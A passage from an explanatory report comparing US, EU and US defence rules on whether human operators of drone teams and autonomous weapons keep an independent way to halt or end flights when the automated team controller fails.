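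### The unfinished Part 108

The valley drones would also fly behind ridges, but Part 107 normally requires the pilot or an observer to see the aircraft. The proposed Part 108 would cover routine flights beyond visual line of sight. The FAA published the proposal almost a year after its September 2024 deadline. *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026) noted in July that the content of the final rule was not yet public, and AVweb reported on 3 December that the review was still under way. The Part 108 requirements described below are therefore from the proposal, and the final rule may differ.

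The proposal divides human responsibility between two roles. An operations supervisor is responsible for overall safety, compliance and adequate staff training, according to Autonomy Global's *White Paper Part 108 NPRM* (2025). Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained* describes the flight coordinator's role as tactical oversight of the aircraft. The coordinator can monitor several drones at once and needs no pilot certificate. FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* reports that the FAA would judge each operator's plan for flying several drones case by case, which would replace the fixed limit of one.

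The FAA's proposed Part 108 deliberately limits the flight coordinator's influence, under a principle called simplified user interaction. DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025) quotes the proposal's reason, which is that the industry has come to rely more on technology and less on human intervention for safe flight. According to DLA Piper (2025), industry groups objected to the loss of manual control and to the end of new Part 107 waivers for flights beyond visual line of sight, which would remove the existing alternative.

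The proposal, as these accounts describe it, requires supervision through the automation, with no separate way to bypass it. This is defensible for a single well-tested delivery drone, because an uncertified coordinator with a joystick could do more harm than good. The argument is much weaker for a hold button, which takes no piloting skill. Letting the hold command bypass the automation would not conflict with simplified interaction.

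Much will depend on the standards written under the rule. FAA's *Fact Sheet BVLOS* explains that aircraft of up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kilograms) could fly without a traditional airworthiness certificate. Manufacturers would instead develop and test them against standards that industry agrees on and the FAA accepts. A requirement that a hold must work while the team controller is frozen would fit well in such a standard and would probably be easier to add there than to the regulation.

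The proposal would also require crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to yield to the drones in some circumstances. According to AVweb, the exceptions include aircraft arriving at or leaving airports and heliports. A flight coordinator would therefore need to know whether an approaching aircraft is broadcasting before deciding who gives way. This adds a step to the understanding stage of an intervention. The FAA reopened comments on these provisions in January 2026. A later Government Accountability Office report found gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between crewed and uncrewed aircraft.

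### European containment

European rules start from the risk of each operation. A flight that falls outside the simplest category and fits no standard scenario normally needs an authorization based on a risk assessment. JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, developed the usual method, the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). The applicant estimates the danger to people on the ground, based on the aircraft's size and speed and the number of people below, and the danger in the air, based on the chance of meeting other aircraft. Together, the two estimates determine an assurance level from I to VI. Higher levels require the applicant to supply more evidence that the aircraft, crew and procedures are safe.

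Containment is a separate step that protects people next to the planned flight area. At SORA 2.0's basic level, no probable failure may take the drone out of its operational volume. At the enhanced level, the drone may leave that volume less than once in 10,000 flight hours, and no single failure may carry it past the ground risk buffer. Version 2.5, which JARUS published in 2024, grades containment as low, medium or high.

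The single-failure rule comes close to requiring an independent path. SORA 2.0 applies it to the aircraft and to any external system that supports the operation, which would include a team controller. If a controller fault could send a drone past the buffer, the applicant needs something else to stop the drone. But an automatic cut-off at the boundary would be enough, without any human command. The frozen team in the helicopter example never left its permitted area, so it could have met every containment requirement even though the operator could not move any of the drones.

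Containment figures for one aircraft also need care when an operator applies them to a team. Twelve drones flying for an hour accumulate twelve flight hours, so at a rate of one exit per 10,000 flight hours, a drone would cross the boundary in about one mission in 830. If a team-controller fault causes the exits, such missions would be rarer, but people beside the flight area might face all twelve drones at once.

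The EU's product rules for drones, Delegated Regulation 2019/945 as amended in 2020, include a class called C6 for certain flights beyond visual line of sight. The pilot of a C6 drone must have a means of ending the flight. Both this means and the way of activating it must be independent of the automatic flight control and guidance system. Ending the flight this way must force the drone down and prevent it from flying horizontally under power.

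This is the clearest civil rule on the subject, and a designer could adapt it for a team by adding "and of the team controller". The addition matters because the rule separates the stop command only from the autopilot, and both could still pass through the same ground station. The rule also covers only the most drastic order, so an operator with a C6 drone above a road is guaranteed a way to drop it but may not be able to make it hover.

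### Human judgement in US defence policy

Armed drones in the United States come under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, reissued in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The word "appropriate" is broad enough that a commander may exercise judgment by choosing the area, time limit and type of target before launch. The directive does not require a person to approve each attack.

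The directive has more concrete requirements for stopping a weapon. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or seek further operator input. The interface must give trained operators clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The directive also applies the department's ethical principles for AI, which include the ability to "disengage or deactivate" a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour.

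The directive's most useful sentence for a designer is its glossary definition of an operator-supervised autonomous weapon as one that lets operators intervene and end engagements before damage becomes unacceptable, "including in the event of a weapon system failure". If the team controller counts as part of the weapon, the operator's command must still work during at least some controller failures. This nearly requires a command path independent of the controller, but the directive never specifies one. It also recognizes autonomous weapons that are not operator-supervised, so this condition applies to only one category.

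Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform that loses communications may not select and attack targets that an authorized operator had not already chosen. CODE's aircraft, which engaged new simulated targets during a blackout, would not fit in that category and would have to qualify as an autonomous weapon, which normally needs a review by senior officials before development and again before use. The directive does not cover unarmed drones, so it does not require an override for a military reconnaissance team that uses them.

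Newer guidance is just as general. According to *GURU*, a June 2026 presidential memorandum on national security requires AI in service to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable under rigorous testing. A buyer can write a test for these requirements into the contract. For an armed drone team, one clause could require the supplier to freeze the team controller in the middle of a simulated attack and show that the operator's order still ends the attack before the first simulated weapon is released.
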